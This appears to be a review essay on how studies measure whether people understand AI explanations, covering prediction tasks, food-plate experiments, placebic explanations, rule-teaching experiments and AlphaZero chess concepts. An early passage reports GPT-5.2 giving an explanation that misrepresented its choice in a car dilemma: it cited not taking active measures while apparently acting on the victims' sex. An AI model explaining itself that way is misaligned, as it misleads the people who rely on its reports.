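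Average scores can also hide seriously misleading explanations. In 5% to 15% of Mayne and colleagues' cases, depending on the model, all five simulators predicted wrongly after reading the explanation. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It let the car continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, killing the men in both cases.

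A faithful explanation can still receive a low score. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that the same model can give different answers, and different explanations, to an identical question. Mayne and colleagues calculated that, for one model, a simulator that knew the model's most likely answer to every question would achieve a normalized gain of only 78%. The actual gain was 36%, so randomness accounts for less than half of the shortfall. Readers can also predict wrongly because their factual assumptions differ from the model's. If a model explains that omnivores can use chopsticks, a reader will expect it to answer that pigs can. But if the model wrongly classifies pigs as non-omnivores, it may answer no without contradicting its explanation.

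Accurate predictions may be enough for someone who only wants to know what a model will do in ordinary cases, regardless of how they arrived at those predictions. Someone who suspects a particular cause needs follow-up questions that change only that cause. For example, if a rejected job applicant wants to know whether her age counted against her, the useful test item is an application identical to hers except for the age.

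## The food-plate experiments and the trouble with ratings

People who work with an AI system usually see its output on the screen and have to decide what to do with it. They rarely have to predict it, so a study that asks them to is using a proxy task, a simplified stand-in for the task they would really do with the AI. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether this substitution is safe. They gave one group a prediction task and another a real decision, using the same pictures and nearly the same explanations, and asked both groups for ratings.

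### One set of plates, two tasks

Both studies used 24 photographs of plates of food. For each plate, the question was whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of its nutrients. A simulated AI got 18 of the 24 right, so it was 75% accurate.

The example-based explanations showed four other plates with known fat content that the AI had picked as similar. The viewer had to work out what the plates had in common. The rule-based explanations listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised. They were rule-based only in a loose sense, since the viewer had to supply the rule, such as that bacon is fatty, and apply it to the plate. Both types could expose a mistake. On one plate, the AI listed avocados and bacon where the photograph showed apples and beets. On another, it mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, which a viewer could tell from the four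 plates it had picked.

In the first study, 183 people (after exclusions) saw each plate with its true fat content and an explanation, and predicted the AI's answer. In the second, people judged the fat content themselves. The analysis included 102 of the 113 people recruited. Of these, 18 had no help, 19 saw the AI's recommendation without an explanation, and 65 saw the recommendation with an explanation. Everyone who saw explanations had examples for 12 plates and ingredient lists for the other 12. The AI was wrong about three plates in each half.

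In the real task, people without help were right 46% of the time, about what they would get by guessing. Those who saw only the recommendations were right 68% of the time, and those who also saw explanations were right 74% of the time. Buçinca and colleagues report the gain from explanations as significant (p = .02), but they treated about 2,000 answers from 84 people as independent, so the evidence is weaker than that p-value implies. Copying the AI every time would have scored 75%, more than any group did.

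| | Examples | Ingredient lists |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI** | | |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Share who preferred this AI | 62% | 38% |
| Correct predictions, all plates | 64% | 64% |
| Correct predictions, AI's errors | 40% | 41% |
| **Judging the fat content** | | |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Share who preferred this AI | 37% | 63% |
| Correct judgements, AI right | 78% | 81% |
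| Correct judgements, AI wrong | 63% | 48% |

People who predicted the AI's decisions trusted and preferred the version with examples. People who made the decision themselves trusted and preferred the version with ingredient lists, and 68% of them called it more helpful. Yet they recognised more of the AI's errors with examples (p = .01), rejecting about 1.9 of the three wrong recommendations, compared with 1.4 with ingredient lists. Their ratings of how well they understood the AI's recommendations did not reflect this difference either, as they were similar for both types of explanation (p = .51).

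With examples, people overruled the AI on 63% of the plates it had wrong and 22% of those it had right. With ingredient lists, the figures were 48% and 19%. The gap was wider with examples, so they did not simply make people more suspicious, but the benefit was too small to produce a significant difference in overall accuracy. Buçinca and colleagues compared the two explanations on the AI's errors only with each other, not with bare recommendations, so the examples may have helped people or the ingredient lists may have made them less alert.

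The researchers repeated both studies with almost the same set-up and got the same main results.

### Why the tasks disagreed

Buçinca and colleagues attribute the reversal to mental effort. Participants in the prediction task had to read the explanation to predict the AI's answer, and they rated the ingredient lists as more demanding than the examples. The researchers think this is why these participants preferred the examples. In the real task, deciding how fatty a meal was, people could avoid the effort by accepting the AI's answer. They may also have taken the more demanding explanation as a sign of a more competent AI.

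A third study offers some support. Eleven people did the real task in person while thinking aloud, which makes it hard to skip an explanation. Eight of them preferred the examples, as most people had in the prediction task. If they had shared the preferences of the online group that did the real task, there would have been only about a 2% chance of eight or more choosing the examples. But most of the eleven were graduate students, who may differ from online workers in other ways.

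None of the studies measured attention directly, such as by recording how long people looked at the explanations. Besides using different tasks, the two online studies gave people different information. People predicting the AI's output could see the true fat content, and the explanations in the real task stated the AI's recommendation. Either difference could affect which explanation people liked.

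The reversal also appears mostly in the ratings. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two types of explanation in either task. The scores differed only on the AI's errors, which people had to foresee in one task and reject in the other. The apartment-price experiments had already separated these two abilities.

The prediction scores were low, too. The true fat content was on the screen, so anyone who always gave the true answer would have matched the AI on 75% of plates, but participants averaged 64%. They foresaw about 40% of the AI's errors and wrongly predicted an error on about 28% of the plates it got right, so they had only a little ability to tell when the AI would be wrong. No group made predictions without explanations, so we can't tell how much of that ability came from the explanations.

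### What people can understand and what they use

A prediction test can still be useful, because it measures what people can get from an explanation when they pay attention to it. Baer and colleagues defend their own prediction task this way. They accept that good predictions need not lead to good decisions, but call prediction a minimal requirement. If an explanation can't help people predict an AI in a controlled setting, where they have nothing else to rely on, it is unlikely to improve their decisions in practice.

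The distinction affects what a designer should fix. Suppose patients can answer questions about a medicine leaflet when a researcher makes them read it, but take the wrong dose at home. Rewriting the leaflet may not help, because they don't read it at home. If they also fail the questions, the leaflet needs work. Similarly, a designer who finds good prediction scores but poor decisions should look at how the system presents its advice. Buçinca and colleagues point to an experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen in which people made the best decisions when they had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's recommendation.

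The food-plate results weaken the case for using prediction scores to choose between explanations. The two types did equally well on prediction, but one was clearly better at helping people reject bad advice. A researcher who had run only the first study would have had no reason besides the ratings to prefer either type.

Whether a task is a proxy also depends on what the explanation is for. Prediction is the real task for an auditor who has to say how a system will treat next month's applicants. Discussing the food-plate studies, Shymanski and colleagues say that decisions made together with the AI are the right measure when the aim is a better team, but that the aim of their own pension explanations was for people to understand how to choose well.

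### How studies usually measure understanding

Many studies do not test understanding. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) narrowed 13,860 database records to 82 studies in which people evaluated explanations from a working AI system. Most of these studies involved people with medical training. Only 33 of the 82 measured understanding. Of those, 17 relied solely on participants' own reports, and just two used questionnaires to test what participants believed about how the system worked. The reviewers call this surprising because people are known to overestimate their own understanding.

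Some of the ratings also mix up understanding the explanation with understanding the system. In a study of a clinical tool called CORONET, one statement was about whether a chart was easy to interpret, and another was about whether the user knew when and why the tool might be wrong. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues found both kinds of understanding in twelve studies and warn against substituting one for the other. In one study they reviewed, medical experts could read the charts and pick out the most influential factors but still did not understand the model.

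The reviewers excluded simulated AIs, so studies like the food-plate experiments would not have qualified. Their figures cover healthcare and can't be applied directly to the whole field, but broader reviews describe similar habits. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) lists three outcomes that studies with non-experts usually measure: performance on a task, knowing when to trust the model, and self-reported understanding and trust. It also cites a 2024 survey by Yao Rong and colleagues, who found that results were often inconsistent across studies and blamed this mainly on differences in measurement. One team may report that an explanation improved understanding because people liked it, while another reports no improvement because scores did not rise.

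A test that replaces ratings still has to be fair. In *Conversational Explanations* (2025), participants had to pick the most accurate of three image classifiers. All three gave the same answers for the five images shown, so participants had to rely on the explanations to tell them apart. However, the researchers chose images for which the more accurate classifiers had more reasonable-looking explanations. A participant could do well by picking the most sensible-looking explanation, a strategy that would fail for a model that is accurate for odd reasons.

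### Explanations with no information

Researchers can check a rating by seeing whether it drops when the explanation gives no information. They call such an explanation placebic, after the placebo in medicine. The psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues introduced the idea in 1978, after finding that people would accept an uninformative excuse for a small inconvenience.

In the pension experiment of December 2025, one of the three groups received such explanations. When the best age to claim was 70, these participants read that "filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run". The screen had already told them that 70 was the best age, so they learned nothing new. The group given useful explanations also read the reason, the person's long lifespan. In the test that followed, people given useful explanations were off from the best age by an average of 2.52 years, compared with 3.05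 years for those given placebic explanations and 2.87 years for those given none.

The two groups that received explanations were equally satisfied with the AI agent that supplied them. An equivalence test ruled out a difference of more than half a point on a seven-point scale (p = .048). Shymanski and colleagues conclude that one cannot identify a good explanation from satisfaction ratings.

That conclusion holds for the statements behind this rating, which included "I enjoyed the AI agent", but it is less secure for perceived understanding. Participants also rated whether the explanations had helped them to understand the scenarios and solve later ones. The useful explanations scored 0.3 standard deviations higher on this measure, but the difference was not significant (p = .09). With 63 people in each group, the experiment had only about a 40% chance of detecting a true difference of that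 size. The researchers could not show that the ratings were equivalent either.

Some ratings did correlate with performance. People who made smaller errors thought the practice had prepared them better (r = −0.39 between rating and error) and gave the explanations more credit (r = −0.32). But they gave these ratings after a test that showed them their error and their bonus after every answer, so they may have been reporting their results rather than judging how well they had understood.

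*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) describes an earlier version of the experiment that taught two chess tactics, forks and pins. A placebic explanation might be that a move was "the most advantageous", while a useful one was that it forked the king and rook with a pawn. On test puzzles, people given useful explanations did better than those given placebic ones (p = .024), but not significantly better than those given none. Satisfaction and perceived explanatory power did not differ significantly, and the useful explanations were, if anything, rated lower for explanatory power.

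The chess result is weaker than the pension one. The researchers discarded 163 of 371 attempts at test puzzles because people did not finish, took more than five minutes or made more than ten mistakes. Those are also signs of not understanding the tactic, so the filter may have removed many of the failures the test was supposed to count. The score also rewarded speed as well as accuracy.

In both experiments, the researchers expected placebic explanations to satisfy people more than no explanation, but neither experiment found this effect. The results are therefore evidence that people may fail to distinguish a good explanation from an empty one, but not that any explanation will satisfy them.

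### A rating as the main result

Researchers still use ratings as their main measure. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (November 2026), Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel had a language model write explanations of technical charts and heatmaps. Their 128 participants saw seven such images, once with the text and once without, and the order of the two conditions was random. After each image, they rated the statement "I understand how the model works" from 1 to 5. The average rose from 3.61 without the text to 3.96 with it (p < .001). Trust in the model's predictions rose from 3.76 to 4.01.

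The increase in ratings is well established. It appeared for all seven images, among the 75 people who passed every attention check, and in a separate sample of 63 people that used explanations from an older language model. Its meaning is less clear because nobody had to answer a question about a chart. Without an explanation, people saw only the image, a description of the use case, the origin of the data and the name of the chart type. The study therefore cannot separate the effect of the explanations' content from the effect of having an explanation to read. Comparing the explanations with placebic text of the same length would have helped.

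One of the explanations was also close to advertising. The researchers had told the language model to mention any accuracy improvements the original studies reported, so the text for a heatmap of a faulty circuit board ended by saying that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. This is a good reason to trust the heatmap, but it doesn't help anyone understand how the model works. Of the seven images, the circuit board had the largest increase in perceived understanding, at 0.53 points.

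Participants spent only about 5% longer on pages with an explanation, which was not a significant difference, even though the circuit-board text is about 200 words long. The text may have saved them time puzzling over the image, or many may have skimmed it.

Truss and colleagues acknowledge that a logical-sounding text could create an illusion of understanding, and that their results are consistent with either an illusion or real understanding. For high-stakes uses, they recommend adding comprehension checks and error-detection tasks. They also found that almost all of the increase in trust was statistically associated with the increase in perceived understanding. That would happen if understanding leads to trust, but also if people who like a page rate it higher on both questions.

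### What ratings can show

Ratings are the right measure of people's experiences. If a bank wants to know whether refused applicants feel they were given a proper reason, it has to ask them. Ratings can also identify explanations that people find tiresome or wouldn't bother to open. The food-plate studies suggest that this matters, because an explanation that people ignore can't help them. Lage and colleagues' rule experiments showed that people can judge fairly well how hard a rule was to use right after using it.

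Ratings are much less reliable for comparing how well two explanations work. In *Transferable XAI* (2026), which had 222 participants, people estimated an AI's output more accurately with explanations designed to carry over from one task to a related one. But their subjective ratings did not differ significantly from those of people who received other explanations. Ratings of understanding can also fall after people try to explain what they understood, so the results depend on when people are asked.

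The study by Baer and colleagues, in which people predicted how an AI would sort curves, shows how ratings can be a poor measure of an individual's understanding. Five ratings of the heatmap explanations correlated strongly with each other (r = 0.65 to 0.83), but overall none correlated above 0.24 with the accuracy of people's predictions. These correlations with accuracy ranged from 0.28 to 0.43 when the heatmaps were fully correct, and mostly fell to around zero when they were less accurate.

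Luck explains part of that fall. In the group with the worst heatmaps, nearly everyone was guessing, so most of the variation in scores was random and no rating could have tracked it. But in the group whose heatmaps were 85% correct, scores varied far more than luck would produce, and most of the ratings were still unrelated to them.

A rating is more informative alongside a test score. *SimXAI* (2026), a study in which 30 people questioned two AI agents about a diabetes dataset, records both the accuracy of the participants' answers and their opinions of the agents. With both measures, researchers can look for people who are confident but wrong. These people may be the most likely to misuse an AI system. In Baer and colleagues' study, 37% of the group with the worst heatmaps agreed that they understood how the AI worked, but the group as a whole predicted its behavior little better than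 chance.

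## Teaching people a rule that a machine learned

A more demanding check than any rating is to teach people something and see whether they get better at it. In 1988 the AI researcher Donald Michie proposed judging machine learning this way. He described three levels:

- weak: the system's predictions improve as it gets more data;
- strong: the system also states what it has learned in symbols, such as a written rule;
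- ultra-strong: the system teaches its finding to people, who then perform better than they would by studying the same data alone.

A bank's software would be ultra-strong if clerks who read the rule it learned judged new applications better than clerks who studied only past applications. The clerks who read the rule would not have to do as well as the software.

### From Michie's criterion to a test score

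According to Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, nobody had documented an attempt to meet the ultra-strong level, mainly because there was no working definition of comprehending a rule. They took theirs from school reading tests, in which a child reads a passage and answers questions about it. For a rule P and a group of people S, comprehensibility is

C(S, P) = the mean accuracy with which people in S use P to classify new cases, after studying P briefly and without seeing it again

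The new cases are a random sample of those the rule covers. Hiding the rule keeps people from passing the test by following written instructions.

The rules came from inductive logic programming, a method that searches for logical rules that fit a set of examples and background facts. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) reports that researchers had used it in the early 1990s to study how variants of the antibiotic trimethoprim bind to an enzyme. The rules it produces are lines of code in a language such as Prolog, which a trained person can read.

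Muggleton and colleagues first looked at what makes such rules hard to understand. They gave 78 students with some Prolog training the definitions of four family relations, without the relations' names, and asked seven questions about each. The hardest was "ancestor", which is defined in terms of itself, as a parent or a parent of an ancestor. The 32 students who worked out what it meant averaged 5.75 out of 7, compared with 3.08 for the 39 who gave it a wrong name. This experiment did not quite follow the definition of comprehensibility, because the page with the first question showed the rule again.

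The test of Michie's criterion used an invented chemistry problem with the same logical structure as "grandparent". Of 43 students, 22 saw some test results and tried to work out the rule themselves, but only one succeeded. The other 21 averaged 1.76 out of 7 on new questions, then read the machine's rule and averaged 5.24 on an equivalent set (p < 0.001).

Some of that gain could come from practice. The other 21 students in the experiment read the rule without first trying to find it, and averaged 4.33. It is fairer to compare their score with that of the students who had only examples, because neither group had taken the test before. The gap is about 2.6 points, or 2.3 counting the student who found the rule alone, and either gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

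The low score without the rule is still odd. Five of the seven questions asked whether a statement was true, so guessing on those alone should have earned about 2.5 points. Many students probably answered "don't know", so some of the gain may reflect greater willingness to answer. Hase and Bansal avoided this problem in their prediction tests by making everyone answer every question.

### The explanatory effect

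Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, turned the comparison into a formula. The explanatory effect, E_ex, is the mean score of people taught by the machine (C_ex) minus the mean score of people who studied only the examples (C):

E_ex = C_ex − C

Both groups come from the same population, and the machine learns from the same examples that the second group studies.

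In the chemistry experiment, students who went straight to the rule scored 4.33 out of 7 (62%), and students given only examples scored 25%, an effect of +37 percentage points.

The effect can also be negative. Suppose a bank's rule has six exceptions. People who read the rule mix up the exceptions and judge 55% of new applications correctly. Another group sees only past decisions, notices that people with high incomes and low repayments usually get loans, and scores 70%. The effect is 55 − 70 = −15 percentage points. This can happen even when the explanation is accurate.

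### When an explanation makes players worse

Ai and colleagues first looked for both kinds of effect in noughts and crosses, but found no consistent effect in any of three groups, partly because many adults already played well. They then disguised noughts and crosses as the Island Game, in which players take turns claiming one of nine territories on three islands. A player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource, which correspond to the rows, columns and diagonals of the original.

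A program called MIPlain learned how to win from positions one, two or three moves away from victory. Its rules count "pairs". A player has a pair when she holds two of the three territories she needs and the last one is free.

| Position | The machine's rule | Effect of explaining it |
|---|---|---|
| Win in one move | Make the move that wins | No clear difference |
| Win in two moves | Make a move that gives you two pairs and leaves your opponent none | Better than studying examples (p = 0.028) |
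| Win in three moves | Make a move that gives you one pair. After your opponent blocks it, make a move that gives you two pairs and leaves your opponent none | Scores fell (p = 0.005) |

These results come from 58 online workers. The researchers chose people with middling scores on a first test of 15 positions, so there was room to improve. Everyone then practised on other positions and learned which moves were right. Half of them, the taught group, also saw words and pictures explaining why the right move worked and the wrong one failed. The final test used rotated and mirrored versions of the first 15 positions.

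The evidence of harm is stronger than the evidence of benefit. A standard correction for testing three types of position would lower the significance threshold to about 0.017, and only the three-move result meets it. A second sample is too small to resolve the question, because it compared seven students who received explanations with two who didn't.

### Two bounds on complexity

Ai and colleagues propose that an explanation helps only within a "cognitive window" with two bounds. One limits how complicated a rule people can learn. They treat learning as a search through possible rules, and estimate the largest search a group can manage as

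B(P, H) = mⁿ × p^((1 + j)n)

where m is the number of templates for a line of the rule, p is the number of basic concepts, j is the maximum number of conditions in a line, and n is the number of lines that everyone in the group can understand. The game has four templates, two concepts (making a move and counting pairs) and at most two conditions per line, so each line multiplies the number of possibilities by 4 × 2³ = 32.

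The researchers estimated that the online workers could handle two lines, which gives 32² = 1,024 possibilities, and that the students could handle four, which gives about a million. The three-move strategy takes seven lines written out in full, which gives about 34 billion. The theory predicts that explaining a rule will do harm if the rule exceeds the bound. Ai and colleagues think people learned only part of the three-move rule. For example, a player who remembers only "make a pair" may make the wrong pair.

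Under the other bound, an explanation can help only if applying its rule takes less mental work than solving the problem from the basic rules of the game. The researchers measure this work by counting the symbols a person would have to process. A board counts as 10 symbols, one for the board itself and one for each of its nine squares. Finding a single legal move takes 34: 12 for the question, 21 for an answer that contains the boards before and after the move, and 1 for confirming it.

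The machine's rule saves a player no work in finding a win in one move, because it requires the same search an untaught player would make. For a win in two moves, the player can count pairs instead of imagining each of the opponent's replies.

The bounds fit the results, but the experiment doesn't test them independently, because the researchers estimated the two-line and four-line limits from how well these same participants described their strategies in writing. People may also be able to use a rule they can't describe. None of the 86 written descriptions of three-move strategies met the researchers' standard for high quality, yet in every group about half or more of the moves they described were correct. Only one of the three rules exceeded the limit, so something other than its length may have made it harmful.

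If a strategy is hard to learn because it is long, teaching it in parts should help. In *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) taught people with no programming background to order fruit by weight using a balance scale. People learned to sort better if they had first learned to merge two sorted rows, the main step in an efficient sorting method. Explanations of merging also improved their later sorting.

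### The fault-finding trial

In the game experiments, the researchers translated the machine's rules into English by hand. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) used language models to translate the rules instead, and tested whether the explanations could teach people a strategy they would also use elsewhere.

The lessons were about electrical circuits in which a bulb had gone out because one gate, a junction between cables, was faulty. A person could supply power at a chosen point. If the bulb lit up, the fault was before that point; otherwise it was after it. The best test therefore leaves about half of the gates that could be faulty, whatever the result. With eight equally likely gates in a row, testing in the middle always leaves four, while testing after the first gate may leave seven.

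The researchers recruited 150 people online and analysed results from 144, after excluding six who took too long. Everyone did exercises on circuits and got feedback. In addition, 62 people read explanations generated by language models, 42 read short ones written by experts, and 40 read none. All of them then worked without explanations on new circuits and two related kinds of problem, one about water flow and one about searching a list.

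The groups did not differ significantly on circuits (p = .32), water flow (p = .85) or lists (p = .41). The researchers had preregistered these comparisons. A modest benefit is still possible, because with groups of 40 and 62 the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more.

Three language models had helped to choose the generated explanations, and the researchers checked the highest-ranked ones. The models had also rated explanations produced this way above the handwritten ones from the earlier game and sorting studies (p < 0.001). But their criteria included depth, creativity and level of detail, which tend to favour long answers. The experts explained how to choose a test in 38 words, which amounted to picking the test that makes the smaller group of suspects as large as possible. The generated version used more than 300 words and introduced four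 invented tools, including a "Circuit Divider" and a "Group Size Calculator". LLM judges, like LLM simulators, can be a poor guide to what people will get from an explanation.

Ai and colleagues suggest that the generated explanations were too long for a fairly simple task. One was also wrong. If supplying power at point C lights the bulb, every gate between C and the bulb must be working, but according to the explanation, a gate powered by both C and another source could still be faulty. This mistake may have cancelled out some of the benefit of the other explanations.

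The short expert explanations seemed to help some people, but this finding is exploratory. Among the 56 participants who did well on their first problem, those who read expert explanations did better on circuits than those who read none (p = .046, a difference of about one standard deviation) and those who read generated ones (p = .038). On lists, only high scorers who spent longer reading showed an advantage. On water flow, high scorers who read quickly showed one, but only on difficult problems. Some of these subgroups probably had fewer than ten people per condition. When researchers divide participants in several ways, they are likely to find an advantage somewhere by chance, so a new study should test this finding before designers rely on it.

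*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025) found that people can learn a strategy from machines, which the trial doesn't rule out. In some groups, people could learn from machine players that had discovered a strategy of accepting losses, and each later generation learned from the one before. People who learned directly from the machines earned about 400 points more than those in human-only groups, and four generations after the machines the advantage was still about 230 points. Watching a good player may sometimes teach a strategy better than a long explanation, though this experiment didn't compare the two.

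### Near and far transfer

Transfer is using something learned in one situation to solve a problem in another. It is near if the situations are similar and far if they are very different. For someone trained on circuits, a new circuit requires near transfer, and searching a list requires farther transfer.

Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci made this distinction more precise in a 2002 taxonomy. Three of its dimensions describe what a person transfers: the kind of skill, how researchers measure the improvement, and how much the person has to remember or recognise without prompting. The other six describe how the new situation differs from the old one in subject, place, time, purpose, social setting and form, such as speech or writing. In the fault-finding trial, the subject changed from circuits to lists, but people did everything on a screen within a single study. This was a much easier test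 of transfer than asking an electrician to find a leaking pipe a month later.

The best-known experiments on transfer use a medical puzzle. A doctor has to destroy a stomach tumour with rays, but rays strong enough to kill it would also damage the healthy tissue they pass through. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. In *Analogical Problem Solving* (Gick and Holyoak, 1980), people first read about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along several roads at once.

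About 10% of people solve the puzzle without reading a story like this. In Gick and Holyoak's experiments, about 30% solved it after reading the story, and about 75% did once they were told the story might help. The hint didn't explain the story or how it applied, so most of those who failed at first had understood the story well enough to solve the puzzle but hadn't thought to use it.

A person can understand an explanation and still fail a transfer problem, because she may not notice that the idea applies, may not know enough about the new subject, or may make a slip in the working. A tester can separate the first possibility from the others by asking the question, giving a hint such as "think about how you tested the circuits", and asking again. The score after the hint is a better measure of whether people understood, while the score before it better predicts what they will do at work,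 where nobody gives hints.

Many people already know from guessing games that it is efficient to halve the possibilities, so they may search a list well without having learned anything from the circuits. Comparison with the group that got no explanations accounts for this. In the fault-finding trial, however, explanations brought no detectable improvement even on circuits, so the results for water flow and lists can't show whether people would transfer the strategy once they had learned it.

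Transfer also depends on how people learn and when they are tested. In a later experiment with the tumour puzzle, a six-minute gap after the stories left transfer weak when the setting stayed the same and eliminated it when the setting changed. Gick and Holyoak found that stating the general principle along with a single story did little to help people use it unprompted, but reading two different stories did help. The fault-finding lessons used only circuits, so people had no second kind of problem to compare them with.

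## Grandmasters learning chess ideas from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess only by playing against itself and plays far better than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched its neural network for ideas missing from human play and tried to teach them to four of the world's best grandmasters. Unlike the material in the circuit and Island Game lessons, these ideas were not ones a human teacher could already have taught. The researchers had posted a first version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, in October 2023.

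It is hard to test whether someone has learned a chess idea that human experts don't already know. No expert can write the answer key or say what a good answer must contain, so AlphaZero's moves have to serve as the key. The learners also have to be close to the limit of human skill, because a weaker player could improve by learning ideas that any coach knows.

### From the network to the puzzles

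When AlphaZero considers a position, its network turns the board into thousands of numbers. Schut and colleagues represented a concept as a set of weights, v, on those numbers. To find one, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with worse lines from the same search. If z⁺ is the network's numbers at some point in the preferred line and z⁻ its numbers at the same point in a worse one, the weights had to satisfy

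v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, while staying as sparse as possible. A concept is therefore something that the preferred plan has more of than the alternatives. For plans that work by avoiding something, the inequality is reversed. To favour advanced ideas, the researchers used positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, chose different moves.

Two filters then removed most of the candidates. The first checked whether a concept could be taught. The researchers took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the finished version on the concept's positions, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second checked whether a concept was novel, by comparing how well patterns from AlphaZero's games and patterns from grandmasters' games could reconstruct it. Concepts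 passed if AlphaZero's patterns did better, and 27.1% of the remaining candidates failed.

An idea could pass the novelty filter even if some human already knows it. The filter compares two sets of games as AlphaZero's network represents them, and a player may understand something that rarely comes up in human games.

For each remaining concept, the puzzles were positions in which AlphaZero's best plan fitted the weights, and the solution to each was AlphaZero's move.

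### Three phases and four scores

The players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all of whom hold or have held a world title. Each worked on a different set of three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase:

1. Solve 12 or 16 puzzles and write down the reasoning.
2. Study the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and the lines it had calculated.
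3. Solve new puzzles on the same concepts.

The players worked at home and spent hours on each phase. Nobody described the concepts to them or told them which puzzles belonged together, so in the last phase they had to notice for themselves which idea applied, as in a transfer problem without a hint.

| Player | Before | After | Extra puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 5 |
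| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 3 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 2 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) | 1 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) | 11 |

The journal version gives the fourth player's final score as 7 of 15, but it reports a gain of six percentage points, which fits 7 of 16. The preprint's 44% also fits 7 of 16. If the fourth player had 15 puzzles, the final total for all players would be 24 of 51, or 47%.

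All four players improved. The pooled gain is 21 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3 to 39 if every puzzle is treated as independent. The uncertainty is probably larger, because a player's answers on the same concept are likely to be alike. The player who started lowest gained the most and the one who started highest gained the least, which could just be because the first was unlucky in the opening batch and the other was lucky.

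Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which would put the average seven standard errors above zero, but that figure looks like a mistake. Scores can change only by whole puzzles, so with eight rises and two falls that average 0.85 across the 13 concepts, the standard error has to be at least 0.32. The gain may still be statistically significant (p is about 0.02 at best), but it is much less certain than the published standard error implies. The researchers call the study a proof of concept and ask for a larger one.

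### Did the players learn the concepts?

Chance is not the most likely explanation for the improvement, but the study can't show what caused it. Every grandmaster saw AlphaZero's lines between the two batches, so there was no comparison group like the self-study group in the rule-learning experiments. The two batches also contained different puzzles, but the researchers divided them at random, so the second batch could be easier only by luck, and the confidence interval allows for that.

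A bigger problem is that the players may have improved by getting used to AlphaZero's style. The puzzles came from positions in which even a slightly weaker AlphaZero chose the wrong move, and the solutions were often quiet moves that a grandmaster would find strange. After a dozen of these, a player might learn to distrust the natural move and look for a slow regrouping, without grasping any particular concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lessons may have primed the players to look for counterintuitive moves in general, but reply that top players do this anyway. Their reply is fair as far as alertness goes, but even a world champion has to learn what kind of move tends to be correct in a new set of puzzles.

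The researchers ran the relevant control on neural networks, training some student networks on a concept's positions and others on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The networks trained on the concept did much better on new positions for that concept, but they also did better on random positions, so part of the benefit was general. Nobody ran the same comparison with people.

Another reason for doubt is that an answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move, and the researchers did not remove puzzles in which another move was equally good. A player who learned which of two equally good moves AlphaZero plays would score higher without playing any better.

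It is also hard to say what the players were supposed to have learned. The researchers describe one concept as using tactics against an opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive purposes, often by improving piece placement. That description would cover much of good chess, and they concede that it may not be clear what the concept's puzzles have in common.

### What the players' reasoning adds

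In one puzzle for this concept, the grandmaster chose 9.Be3, a natural move that brings out White's bishop. AlphaZero plays 9.Bg5, two squares further along the same diagonal. Black can attack the bishop by pushing a pawn to h6, and the bishop then retreats to e3. The pawn's advance weakens the position of Black's king. In one line, four moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and come out better, whereas the same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were still on h7.

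The grandmaster got no credit for 9.Be3, but a wrong answer can have several causes. The player may not have considered 9.Bg5, or may have wanted to provoke the pawn and then overlooked the queen sacrifice. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, raises this objection to the whole study. It suggests that grandmasters may often know the idea but miss a critical move later in the line, because they calculate less well than AlphaZero.

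Written reasoning can help tell these cases apart. In the preprint, Schut and colleagues describe players who mentioned AlphaZero's move and then rejected it, which they attribute to overthinking. Suppose one player rejects 9.Bg5 because the pawn will only drive the bishop back, and another because giving up the queen looks too risky. Both score zero, but only the second saw the point of the move, despite misjudging the outcome.

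To catch lucky guesses, the researchers marked a correct move wrong if the player's reasons for it were wrong. A player who chose 9.Bg5 merely to attack a knight should therefore get no credit. The rule is sensible, but whoever applies it has to judge the reasons without an agreed statement of the concept.

The same grandmaster also missed 21.Qd2, a quiet queen move in another puzzle for this concept. Commenting on the move, the player explained that it keeps a knight out of e4, protects a pawn on f4 and prepares to push another pawn to b4. The player called that last plan "not natural", since it loosens the position around White's own king. These comments are good evidence that the player could follow AlphaZero's plan, but weaker evidence that the player could find such a plan, because the player had AlphaZero's lines to read.

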